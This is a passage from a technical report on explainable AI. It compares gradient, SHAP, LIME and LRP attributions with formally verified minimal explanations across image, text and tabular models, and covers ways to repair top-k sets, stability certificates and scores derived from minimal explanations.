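An explanation with two more patches is harder to cover. If a method misses each patch independently with a probability of 10%, it covers 53% of six-patch explanations and 43% of eight-patch ones. A random set of ten patches is about 150 times less likely to cover a given eight-patch explanation than a given six-patch one.

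Training changes the size of explanations as much as architecture does. ResNet50-C2 has the same architecture as ResNet50, but its newer training reduced the average explanation from 7.3 to 5.9 patches. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, reduced the average for DeiT-S from 7.7 to 5.8.

The size difference also depends on what replaces the hidden patches. With grey instead of blur, Swin-T's explanations averaged 7.0 patches and ResNet50's averaged 7.7, reversing their order. Swin-T still had more of the smaller sets, with 1,374 compared to ResNet50's 234. The evidence that Swin-T relies on patches jointly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it needs more of them.

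The 90% rule is also stricter than a test that requires only the same label. Swin-T's predicted class may still be the most probable one when its confidence falls by half, so its explanations could be much smaller than eight patches under a label test. Explanations for a model whose confidence drops quickly would shrink less.

### The effect of normalization

Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with changed components to find out which part of the architecture matters. Reducing the area of the image that each layer combines lowered the number of smaller sets by about 40%. They then replaced layer normalization, which rescales the values computed for one image across channels, with batch normalization, which rescales each channel separately using many images. The number of smaller sets fell by another 78% in both models, from 3,090 to 673 in the ConvNeXt variant and from 4,276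 to 943 in the Swin variant.

Changing the normalization gives the best-controlled comparison of architectures in the study, because the training data stayed the same and accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, but the result for coverage is less dramatic. Switching the ConvNeXt variant to batch normalization left the number of minimal sets at 9.3 per image and barely changed their average size, from 6.6 to 6.5 patches. Confidence fell faster as patches were removed, but a top-k set would have needed about as many patches as before. Group normalization, which rescales groups of channels together, increased the average size to 8.0 patches.

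Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few channels dominate the prediction. The strongest channels were more dominant in networks that used it, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the change in behaviour.

### Whether models need the same regions

Explanations of equal size can contain different parts of an image. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) optimize a mask that hides as much of an image as possible while keeping a chosen output of the model nearly unchanged. They report that the masks often kept different regions for different architectures, although they preserved the outputs about equally well. But the optimization returns only one mask, so if several regions are sufficient for a model, the region found for another model might be one of them.

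Jiang and colleagues tested this by ranking pixels with one model's attribution map and revealing them in that order to a second model. They averaged the second model's confidence as the pixels were revealed, on a scale where 0 is its confidence in a blurred image and 1 is its confidence in the full image. Newer networks scored about 0.8 on one another's maps. VGG19, an older convolutional network, scored only 0.65 on maps from ConvNeXt-T, whereas ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 on maps from VGG19. Evidently, ConvNeXt-T could use most of what VGG19 used, but VGG19 could not do the same with what ConvNeXt-T used.

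Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, divide pixels by function. Some are enough for the label when everything else is masked, some must be added to make the set necessary as well, and others only adjust the model's confidence. The three models they tested had different patterns. Such sets can also be fragile. In one example, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to recognize a ladybug, but revealing at most 20 more pixels of the same photograph changed the label to a newt.

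These findings do not transfer directly to text. Commonly used language models have layer normalization or a close relative of it, so they do not differ in the way the layer-normalized and batch-normalized image models do. If layer normalization also encourages joint reliance in text, language models may need many tokens for full confidence and far fewer to keep a label, but the image experiments cannot show whether it does. The nearest verified comparison on text is La Malfa and colleagues' test of Anchors, whose explanations failed more often with a convolutional network than with a fully connected one. The relation between joint reliance and k also holds for text, because it follows from the definitions.

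### Gradients through gates, attention and normalization

Attribution methods can also give wrong results when the minimal explanation stays the same. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs use gates, numbers between 0 and 1, to control how much information they keep. Transformers use attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the next layer and always add up to 1. Both come from curves that flatten near 0 and 1, so once a gate is fully open, the word that opened it gets almost no gradient.

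The following model has a gate controlled by input 1, content supplied by input 2 and a minor contribution from input 3:

f = σ(s) × x₂ + 0.2x₃, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The model outputs "positive" if f is above 0.5, and each input is 0 or 1. In one version, s = 20(x₁ − 0.5), so the gate opens when x₁ passes 0.5. In the other, s = 100(x₁ − 0.9), so it opens at 0.9. Both gates are practically closed at x₁ = 0 and open at x₁ = 1, so the two versions agree on all eight possible inputs. When every input is 1, the only minimal explanation is {1, 2}.

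| Method | Gate opens at | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Top-2 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.2 | {2, 3} |
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.2 | {2, 3} |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | {1, 2} |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | {1, 3} |

The plain gradient misses the gate in both versions. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, detects it because the path crosses the point where the gate opens. But when the gate opens at 0.9, the content affects the output only along the last tenth of the path, so input 2 scores 0.1 and ranks below the unnecessary input 3. No real input shows where the gate opens, so a user would not discover this by testing the model's decisions.

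Attention works similarly. With two tokens, the weight on one of them is exactly σ of the difference between their attention scores. In general, if token i has weight aᵢ and contributes the value vᵢ, the gradient of the combined output with respect to its attention score is

aᵢ × (vᵢ − output)

If the token receives nearly all the attention, the output nearly equals vᵢ, so this gradient is close to zero. The words that directed attention to the token can then look unimportant.

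Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. Doubling the vector doubles both, so the normalized vector stays the same. A network that normalizes each embedding immediately therefore gives almost the same output along the line from the zero vector to the embedding, except very close to zero. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline then have almost no slope to measure, even for a decisive token.

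*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) compares methods that treat some of these components differently. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the network. For transformers, it treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in the normalization as constants. This avoids some of the distorted gradients but gives inputs no credit for directing attention. Treating the gate in the example as a constant would leave input 1 with a score of zero. A variant called AttnLRP does give the attention weights a share of the credit.

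### Two networks with identical decisions

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) isolates the second cause by setting the weights of LSTMs by hand. In one task, the input is a string of the letters a, b, c and d, and the correct output is "true" if the string contains a followed by b, b by c, c by d, or d by c, with or without letters in between. Hao built two networks that solve the task perfectly. One counts letters and pairs. The other imitates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, and overwrites its memory after every letter.

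Both networks classify every string identically, so they have the same minimal explanations. If any letter may replace any other, "aacb" has two, the first a with the b and the second a with the b. In the automaton network, however, plain gradients, gradient times input and LRP gave a non-zero score only to the last letter when explaining the predicted class. The two highest-scoring letters would be the b and an arbitrary one of the other three, which all tie at zero.

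Hao measured the difference on 100 random strings by repeatedly deleting the letter with the highest score, and recalculating the scores, until the output changed. These are the average shares of the string that each method deleted, where lower is better:

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Replacing each letter alone with zeros | 61.8% | 52.6% |
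| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated Gradients was close to the best possible result for the counting network and barely better than random for the automaton network. Both networks are LSTMs, so a user who knew only the architecture could not have known which method to choose. The test measures which letters break a prediction rather than which guarantee it, and trained networks rarely have weights as extreme as these. But the test holds the inputs, accuracy and decisions fixed, which no comparison of trained models here does.

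### Planted shortcuts in LSTM and BERT classifiers

Researchers can run a similar test on trained models by giving them a simple rule to learn. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* added invented tokens to examples from three text datasets and set each label according to those tokens. Under the simplest rule, one token determines the label. Under another, a token determines the label only if a second special token is also present. Under a third, the label depends on the order of two tokens.

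An LSTM and BERT both learned the rules, with at least 99.7% accuracy on test sets where every text contained a shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the remaining words did not reveal the label. The researchers also planted shortcuts that contradicted the original label and got very similar results. This is strong evidence that the models used the planted tokens, although no verifier checked that those tokens were sufficient.

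The tests measure precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens, so precision equals recall. They also measure how far down the ranking a user must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The table gives the results for ordered pairs in short film reviews from SST-2.

| Method | LSTM: precision | LSTM: depth needed | BERT: precision | BERT: depth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.51 | 15 | 1.00 | 2 |
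| Gradient times input | 0.92 | 3 | 0.31 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.83 | 6 | 0.31 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 0.71 | 12 | 0.71 | 5 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 4 | 0.77 | 5 |

The best method for one model is among the worst for the other. When two tokens are planted, a precision of p means that the top-2 set contained both tokens in a share of the texts between 2p − 1 and p. The gradient norm therefore covered both tokens in nearly every text with BERT, but in between 2% and 51% of texts with the LSTM. Integrated Gradients with the mask baseline covered both in between 42% and 71% of texts with BERT.

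In longer texts, a low-ranked token greatly increased how far down the ranking one had to go. On IMDb reviews, which are about ten times as long, the precision of Integrated Gradients on BERT with the mask baseline fell only from 0.71 to 0.61, but the average depth needed rose from 5 to 83 tokens. With the gradient norm, the average depth needed was still only 2 tokens.

The two models learned the same rule from the same data, so different minimal explanations probably didn't cause such large changes. But the models differed in size and pretraining as well as architecture. BERT had about 109 million parameters and extensive pretraining on other text, while the LSTM had about 5 million and started with only pretrained word vectors. Each result also comes from a single training run.

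The researchers suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information directly past each layer, make its gradients less noisy, but this remains a hypothesis. Layer normalization might explain why, in the table, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision on BERT for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Using more steps or explaining the probability instead of the raw score made no difference.

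A flat path would produce this pattern. At the start, BERT adds position information to its embeddings and then normalizes them, so the path is flat if the position information also shrinks towards zero. Scores would then be close to zero with almost arbitrary signs, and a planted token could rank at the bottom as easily as at the top. The mask baseline is not at zero, which would fit its better results, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

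### Known tokens in language models

Arras and colleagues used natural sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They took the verb's subject as the relevant part and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. From a test set of 29,000 sentences, they evaluated only those where the model chose correctly. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-ranked tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit, like LRP, divides the output score among the tokens, mainly by following the attention layers.

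| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The gradient norm tied for first on BERT but was barely better than random on Llama, so its good results with planted tokens in BERT do not justify using it on other transformers. The best method also differed between GPT-2 and Llama but stayed the same for the larger model tested in each family, so model size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

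All models received the same sentences, but they differ in training data, tokenizer and accuracy as well as architecture. Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the results vary so much when most of the components are so similar. A parser chose the subject words, so a model might also have used another clue, such as "these". The test did not include Integrated Gradients or SHAP, and finding one token of the subject is easier than covering a whole explanation.

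Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested Integrated Gradients on five language models and four datasets in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave each model a passage that contradicted what it had memorized. For example, a model would normally answer that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but it was given a passage that placed the club's headquarters in Ankara. If the model then answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should rank the word "Ankara" in the passage highly.

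If replacing "Ankara" with another city would change the answer, the word is necessary, so a top-k set without it does not have full coverage. A set that includes "Ankara" may still lack other necessary words, so passing this test does not establish full coverage.

Integrated Gradients and attention weights did poorly in most of the situations tested. MechLight, a method that Sun and colleagues built from the attention heads most involved in using the context, did best in all of them. These three methods and a fourth, masking single tokens, became less accurate as the context grew. When the prompt contained two passages, Integrated Gradients and masking single tokens tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. A needed word could therefore rank lower because of its position, and a user would have to raise k to include it.

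### Equally accurate models with different attributions

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets. The study compared SHAP feature rankings only for inputs on which all five models made the same prediction, an average of 68.3% of test cases. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of all pairs, at least one feature in one model's top three was missing from the other's top three.

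On an income dataset, the top three features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a tree-based model, while they were education, sex and age for logistic regression. A top-3 set from one model would therefore be a poor guide to the other, even when both predict the same income group.

The comparison uses the same data for every model, but accuracy is only roughly equal, with averages ranging from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost. Models that agree on an observed input can also disagree on the altered inputs that determine whether a set of features is sufficient. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second. The models agree on every real case, but their minimal explanations are {1} and {2}, so their attributions should differ.

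Thackshanaramana argues that model class causes the disagreement, and offers a proof that when features interact, the disagreement persists even with unlimited data because a linear model cannot represent interactions. In another experiment with identical training data, the correlation was 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression and exactly 1 between two XGBoost models with different random seeds. But XGBoost uses no random sampling by default, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. If so, the perfect agreement doesn't show how much different models of the same class would differ.

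The software may also account for part of the gap. The study used an exact version of SHAP for trees and a sampling version for logistic regression. LIME works the same way for both, and its difference in average correlation between the two kinds of pairs was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of using two versions of SHAP.

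The model class seems to matter less for neural networks. The average correlation was 0.83 between two linear models and 0.72 between two tree-based models, but only 0.55 between two neural networks, barely above the 0.51 between a neural network and a model of either other class. Retraining a neural network could therefore change which features appear in its top-k set, even with the same architecture and data.

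## Combining attribution scores with verified explanations

The best attribution method varies from model to model, so users can't tell in advance which ranking to trust. If the model is small enough to verify, they can use a ranking to guide the search for a minimal explanation, correct the top-k set with a verifier, or calculate the scores directly from minimal explanations.

### Attribution scores as a removal order

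The deletion algorithm can use an attribution ranking to order its removals. The natural choice is to try removing the lowest-scoring inputs first, because inputs tried later are more likely to stay in the explanation. The verifier checks every step, so any order produces a minimal explanation, but a bad order may produce one with more inputs.

The five-input linear classifier from an earlier section gives 3 points for input 1, 2 points for input 2, and 1 point each for inputs 3, 4 and 5. It outputs "positive" if the total is at least 3. When all five inputs are 1, three removal orders give three different results:

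| Removal order | Explanation found |
|---|---|
| Lowest SHAP score first, if each input is 1 half of the time: 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 | {1} |
| Lowest SHAP score first, if input 1 is 1 in 90% of the data: 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 | {2, 5} |
| Most points first: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | {3, 4, 5} |

Each run takes five checks, and all three results are minimal.

The removal order affects speed when one check covers several inputs, as in the halving search of VeriX+. Suppose a prediction depends on eight inputs and its only minimal explanation contains two of them. Every order leads to the same explanation here, but the halving search needs 6 checks if those two inputs come last and 11 if they come first and fifth. Testing the inputs one by one needs 8.

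Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured both effects on image classifiers. They compared the older VeriX order, based on setting each pixel to zero or inverting it, with the newer VeriX+ order, which takes the allowed changes into account. These are the averages with the halving search:

| Network | Pixels, older order | Pixels, newer order | Time, older order | Time, newer order |
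|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 29.6 s | 28.4 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 233.8 s | 149.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 292.2 s | 238.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 448.2 s | 371.1 s |

Wu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible. On the traffic-sign network, a more elaborate search called QuickXplain shortened the explanations to 485.0 pixels with the older order, but shortened them by only 0.2 pixels with the newer one.

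The older order ranks pixels by the effect of changing each one completely, although the verifier allows traffic-sign pixels to change by only 1%. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have the same mismatch if their baseline or background data lie far outside the allowed range. They might therefore also produce worse removal orders than a ranking designed for that range, but these experiments did not include either method.

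A sensitivity ranking can even make things worse. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each read only a few features. Some of their models had features in small groups that didn't interact with one another. For these models they could find the smallest explanation by calculating how much of the model's lead each group could cost when some of its features were free, and then having an optimizer choose the fewest features to keep. This makes it possible to see how far the deletion algorithm falls short. The sizes below are average shares of all features:

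| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, sensitivity order | Time, fixed order | Time, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% | 1,334 s | 168 s |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% | 3,064 s | 1,620 s |
| Bike Sharing | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 582 s | 2,216 s |
| HELOC | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% | 2,991 s | 3,216 s |

The sensitivity order produced shorter explanations than the fixed order on six of the nine datasets and longer ones on three. It also made the search almost four times slower on Bike Sharing. Average search times on HELOC approach an hour, so some searches may have hit a time limit and kept features that a longer search would have removed.

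### Repairing a top-k set

We can start from the top-k set instead of the whole input and use the verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, we add inputs until it is. We then run the deletion algorithm to remove any surplus inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues, who checked LIME and Anchors on boosted trees, call these steps validating, repairing and refining in their study's title.

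The film review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" shows why a repair may need to both add and remove words. The toy model returns 0.9 because of "very good", but "good" and "nice" have the highest Shapley values. The verifier rejects this pair because replacing "very" with "quite" lowers the output to 0.7. Adding "very", the third-ranked word, makes the set sufficient. The deletion algorithm must then keep "very" and "good" but can free "nice", which leaves {very, good}.

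With robust sufficiency, a sufficient top-k set stays sufficient as k grows. A binary search over k can therefore find the smallest sufficient top-k set of a 50-token text in about six checks. Every minimal explanation inside that set includes its lowest-ranked token, since the set is insufficient without it. The size of the set is also the smallest k at which the top-k tokens contain a complete minimal explanation, so recording it for many texts would measure coverage directly.

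When the verifier finds a counterexample, it is better to add to the explanation the highest-ranked input that the counterexample changes than the next input in the ranking, which may have nothing to do with the failure.

A completed repair produces a minimal explanation, meaning that no input can be removed from it, though a smaller explanation may exist. The repair doesn't make the original top-k set correct, so an interface that highlights tokens should show the repaired set. If the verifier times out while surplus inputs are being removed, the remaining set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. If it times out before any top-k set passes, only the whole input is certain to be sufficient.

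### Stability certificates

For models too large to verify, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker check that needs only the model's outputs. The check masks every token outside the top-k set, then unmasks up to r of them to see whether the prediction changes. The set has hard stability at radius r if no such addition changes the prediction. The stability rate measures soft stability as the share of these additions that leave the prediction the same.

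The text "never not bad" from an earlier section illustrates the rate. The toy model labels {bad} negative when the other two words are masked. Unmasking either negation makes the label positive, and unmasking both makes it negative again. With a radius of 1, the possible additions are nothing, "never" and "not". Only adding nothing keeps the label, so the rate is 1/3. A radius of 2 also allows adding both words, which keeps the label, so the rate rises to 1/2.

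Long texts have too many additions to test them all, so the method samples them at random. To estimate the stability rate within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738 runs of the model, whatever the model's size or the length of the text. If the user only wants to know whether additions almost never change the prediction,

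N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

samples are enough, provided that every one of them keeps the prediction. This takes 59 runs for the same ε and δ.

Jin and colleagues call the second result a certificate of hard stability, but it allows up to a share ε of the additions to change the prediction. If a 40-token text has 10 tokens in its top-k set and the radius is 3, there are 4,526 possible additions. If unmasking one particular word always flips the label, about 10% of the additions contain that word, and 59 samples will almost certainly include one of them. But if the label flips only when two particular words appear together, only 29 additions contain both, and there is a 68% chance that none of the 59 samples includes one of them. About 90% of the additions have exactly three tokens, so the test provides little evidence about smaller ones.

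An earlier method, MuS, gives a guarantee that covers every addition up to its radius. However, it replaces the model with a smoothed version that averages predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input. If each feature has a probability λ of staying visible, the guarantee extends only to a radius of 1/(2λ). With λ = 1/4, the radius is 2, and smoothing this heavily makes the model less accurate. The sampling method explains the original model, but its results are not certain.

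Neither certificate establishes sufficiency as this report defines it, because the test restores original tokens and never substitutes other words. The test also compares each altered text with the masked text instead of the full one, so a top-k set that has already lost the original label can still be perfectly stable. Users should therefore check the label separately. A stable set need not be minimal either, since the full input is always stable. However, if a mask is an allowed value for every token, a sufficient set is stable at every radius.

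Jin and colleagues tested the top 25% of features from several methods. On image models, LIME and SHAP were more stable than gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, and all of them beat random sets. The differences between methods were much less clear for the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. In one image, LIME's selection preserved the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more patches changed the label to "coral reef".

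### Scores calculated from minimal explanations

A ranking can also summarize the minimal explanations. Suppose a model has four binary inputs. When input 1 is 1, the model outputs 1 if input 2 or input 3 is 1. When input 1 is 0, it outputs 1 only if input 4 is 0. If all four inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the minimal explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Input 4 can affect other predictions but is irrelevant to this one, because it appears in neither explanation.

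The simplest score is formal feature attribution, which Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) proposed in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*. It is the share of minimal explanations that contain a feature:

FFA(i) = (number of minimal explanations containing i) / (number of minimal explanations)

Input 1 is in both explanations and scores 1, inputs 2 and 3 are each in one and score 1/2, and input 4 is in neither and scores 0.

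Biradar, Izza and colleagues, in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, independently proposed the same count without the division, under the name of the Holler–Packel index, which comes from the study of voting power. They also describe two scores that favour short explanations:

Deegan–Packel(i) = sum of 1/|M| over all minimal explanations M containing i

Responsibility(i) = the largest 1/|M| over all minimal explanations M containing i

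A feature that belongs to no minimal explanation has a responsibility of 0.

The corrected SHAP scores introduced earlier are Shapley values where w(S) is 1 if the set S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In this example, adding input 1 completes a sufficient set whenever input 2 or input 3 comes before it. This happens in 2/3 of the orders, so input 1 scores 2/3. In the remaining third, input 1 comes first and the next input completes the set, so inputs 2 and 3 each score 1/6.

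Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, argue that this is too coarse, because it treats all insufficient sets alike even if some rule out far more changes of prediction than others. Their score, AxFi, starts from contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of inputs that can flip the prediction when only they change. If there are n of them, the formula is

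AxFi(i) = (1/n) × sum of w(Y)/|Y| over all contrastive explanations Y containing i

where w(Y) counts the ways of changing the inputs in Y that flip the prediction. A second version, based on the Banzhaf index from voting theory, divides by 2^(|Y|−1) instead of |Y|. In the example, the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, and each can flip the prediction in one way.

| Score | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
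|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP, all inputs equally likely | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | −1/8 |
| Formal feature attribution | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| AxFi, both versions | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Corrected SHAP | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

Ranking ordinary SHAP scores by absolute value gives the top-2 set {1, 4}, which is insufficient. The other scores are all zero for the irrelevant input. For the scores that count minimal explanations, this follows from the definition, since an irrelevant feature belongs to no minimal explanation. Corrected SHAP scores are zero for irrelevant features because adding one to an insufficient set can't make it sufficient. If the enlarged set were sufficient, it would contain a minimal explanation without the irrelevant feature, so the original set would already have been sufficient. AxFi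 scores are zero for irrelevant features because these features don't belong to any contrastive explanation either.

### Choosing among the scores

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their three scores is the only one with a certain list of properties, but no score can have every property one might want. For example, we might want irrelevant inputs to score zero, interchangeable inputs to score the same, all scores to add up to 1, and each input's score to depend only on the minimal explanations that contain it. If {1} is the only minimal explanation, input 1 must then score 1. If {1} and {2} are the only two, each input must score 1/2, although the explanations containing input 1 are the same as before. Corrected SHAP scores add up to 1, so they can't have the last property.

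Formal feature attribution gives higher scores to features that have many interchangeable partners, although *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls it an "unbiased" measure of influence. The score therefore ranks input 2 above input 1 in the five-input linear classifier, as does Deegan–Packel. Responsibility, AxFi and corrected SHAP all rank input 1 first.

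None of these scores guarantees coverage at a given k, and they can fail even without a tie like the one in the earlier example with corrected SHAP scores. Suppose a prediction's minimal explanations are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6}. Inputs 1 and 2 each appear in two explanations and the others in one, so formal feature attribution gives the top-2 set {1, 2}. That set contains no minimal explanation, although every minimal explanation has only two members. If all inputs are binary, corrected SHAP and AxFi also choose {1, 2}, while responsibility gives all six inputs the same score. A ranking combines several alternative explanations into one list, and the inputs that appear in the most explanations don't necessarily form an explanation together.

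The set of all features with non-zero exact scores contains every minimal explanation. But *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) reports that this set is much larger in practice than a single minimal explanation. A user who needs a short sufficient set would do better to ask for one minimal explanation.

The scores are more useful for finding whether a feature matters at all. Biradar and colleagues tested them on models built so that SHAP and LIME would miss their bias. These models used race or gender for realistic inputs but switched to unrelated features for unrealistic ones, which SHAP and LIME often sample. On COMPAS, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of people, compared with 86.7% for the Holler–Packel index and 94.6% for responsibility. On German Credit, SHAP never ranked gender first, while the Holler–Packel index and responsibility did so for 87% and 93% of people. However,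 responsibility often produced ties, and on COMPAS each of the two unrelated features also ranked first for about 61% of people.

### Computation and sampling

Most of these scores require all the minimal explanations of a prediction, and there can be exponentially many. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) describes a search that can stop at any time and calculate the scores from the explanations found so far. At each step, the search frees a set of inputs that includes at least one from every minimal explanation already found. If this can flip the prediction, the search records a contrastive explanation. Otherwise the remaining inputs are sufficient, and deletion shrinks them to a new minimal explanation.

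In the four-input example, the search might first find {1, 3}. Freeing input 1 flips the prediction, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. Freeing input 3 does not flip it, so the search looks among the remaining inputs and finds {1, 2}. It then finds that {2, 3} is a contrastive explanation, and no candidates are left. If the search had stopped after the first step, input 3 would have scored 1 and input 2 would have scored 0. Stopping early can therefore give a relevant input a score of 0, but it never gives an irrelevant input a nonzero score.

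Exact scores are practical only for some kinds of model. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, classes even a single minimal explanation as hard to compute in practice for neural networks until 2022, while random forests and boosted trees were manageable. Huang and colleagues compared average times, apparently in seconds, for AxFi and the weighted form of formal feature attribution, which matches Deegan–Packel:

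| Model and dataset | Weighted formal attribution | AxFi | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0.020 | 0.006 | 26.251 |
| Boosted trees, Diabetes | 0.846 | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Boosted trees, Vehicle | 432.669 | 492.592 | 0.001 |
| Logistic regression, software defects (Qt) | 0.053 | 0.324 | 0.022 |

SHAP was slow on the decision tree only because its fast algorithm for trees did not support the software used to train that tree. The AxFi times also depend on an approximation, because Huang and colleagues drew 5,000 samples for each contrastive explanation instead of counting every change that flips the prediction. If flips are rare enough, the samples may contain none, and a relevant feature could score zero.

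Corrected SHAP has no known polynomial-time exact algorithm, so Marques-Silva and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by averaging over random feature orders and tests sufficiency only on SHAP's sampled inputs. Their settings keep each estimate within 0.0015 of the correct value with 98.5% probability.

Sampling extends the method to a convolutional network for MNIST, whose 784-pixel images are the largest inputs in these experiments. Létoffé and colleagues report that nuSHAP took an average of 48.9 seconds per image, while SHAP took 281.3. On tabular data with up to 180 features, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds. These figures may not include the time spent drawing the samples.

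The error bound covers the sampling of orders but not the sampling of inputs. If the sample of inputs is poor, irrelevant features are no longer guaranteed to score zero. In the four-input example, suppose the only sampled inputs with a different prediction are (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Fixing input 1 rules out the first, and fixing any one of the other inputs rules out the second. The set {1, 4} therefore passes the test, and input 4, which is irrelevant, gets the same score as inputs 2 and 3. If the sample also included (1, 0, 0, 1), {1, 4} would fail the test.
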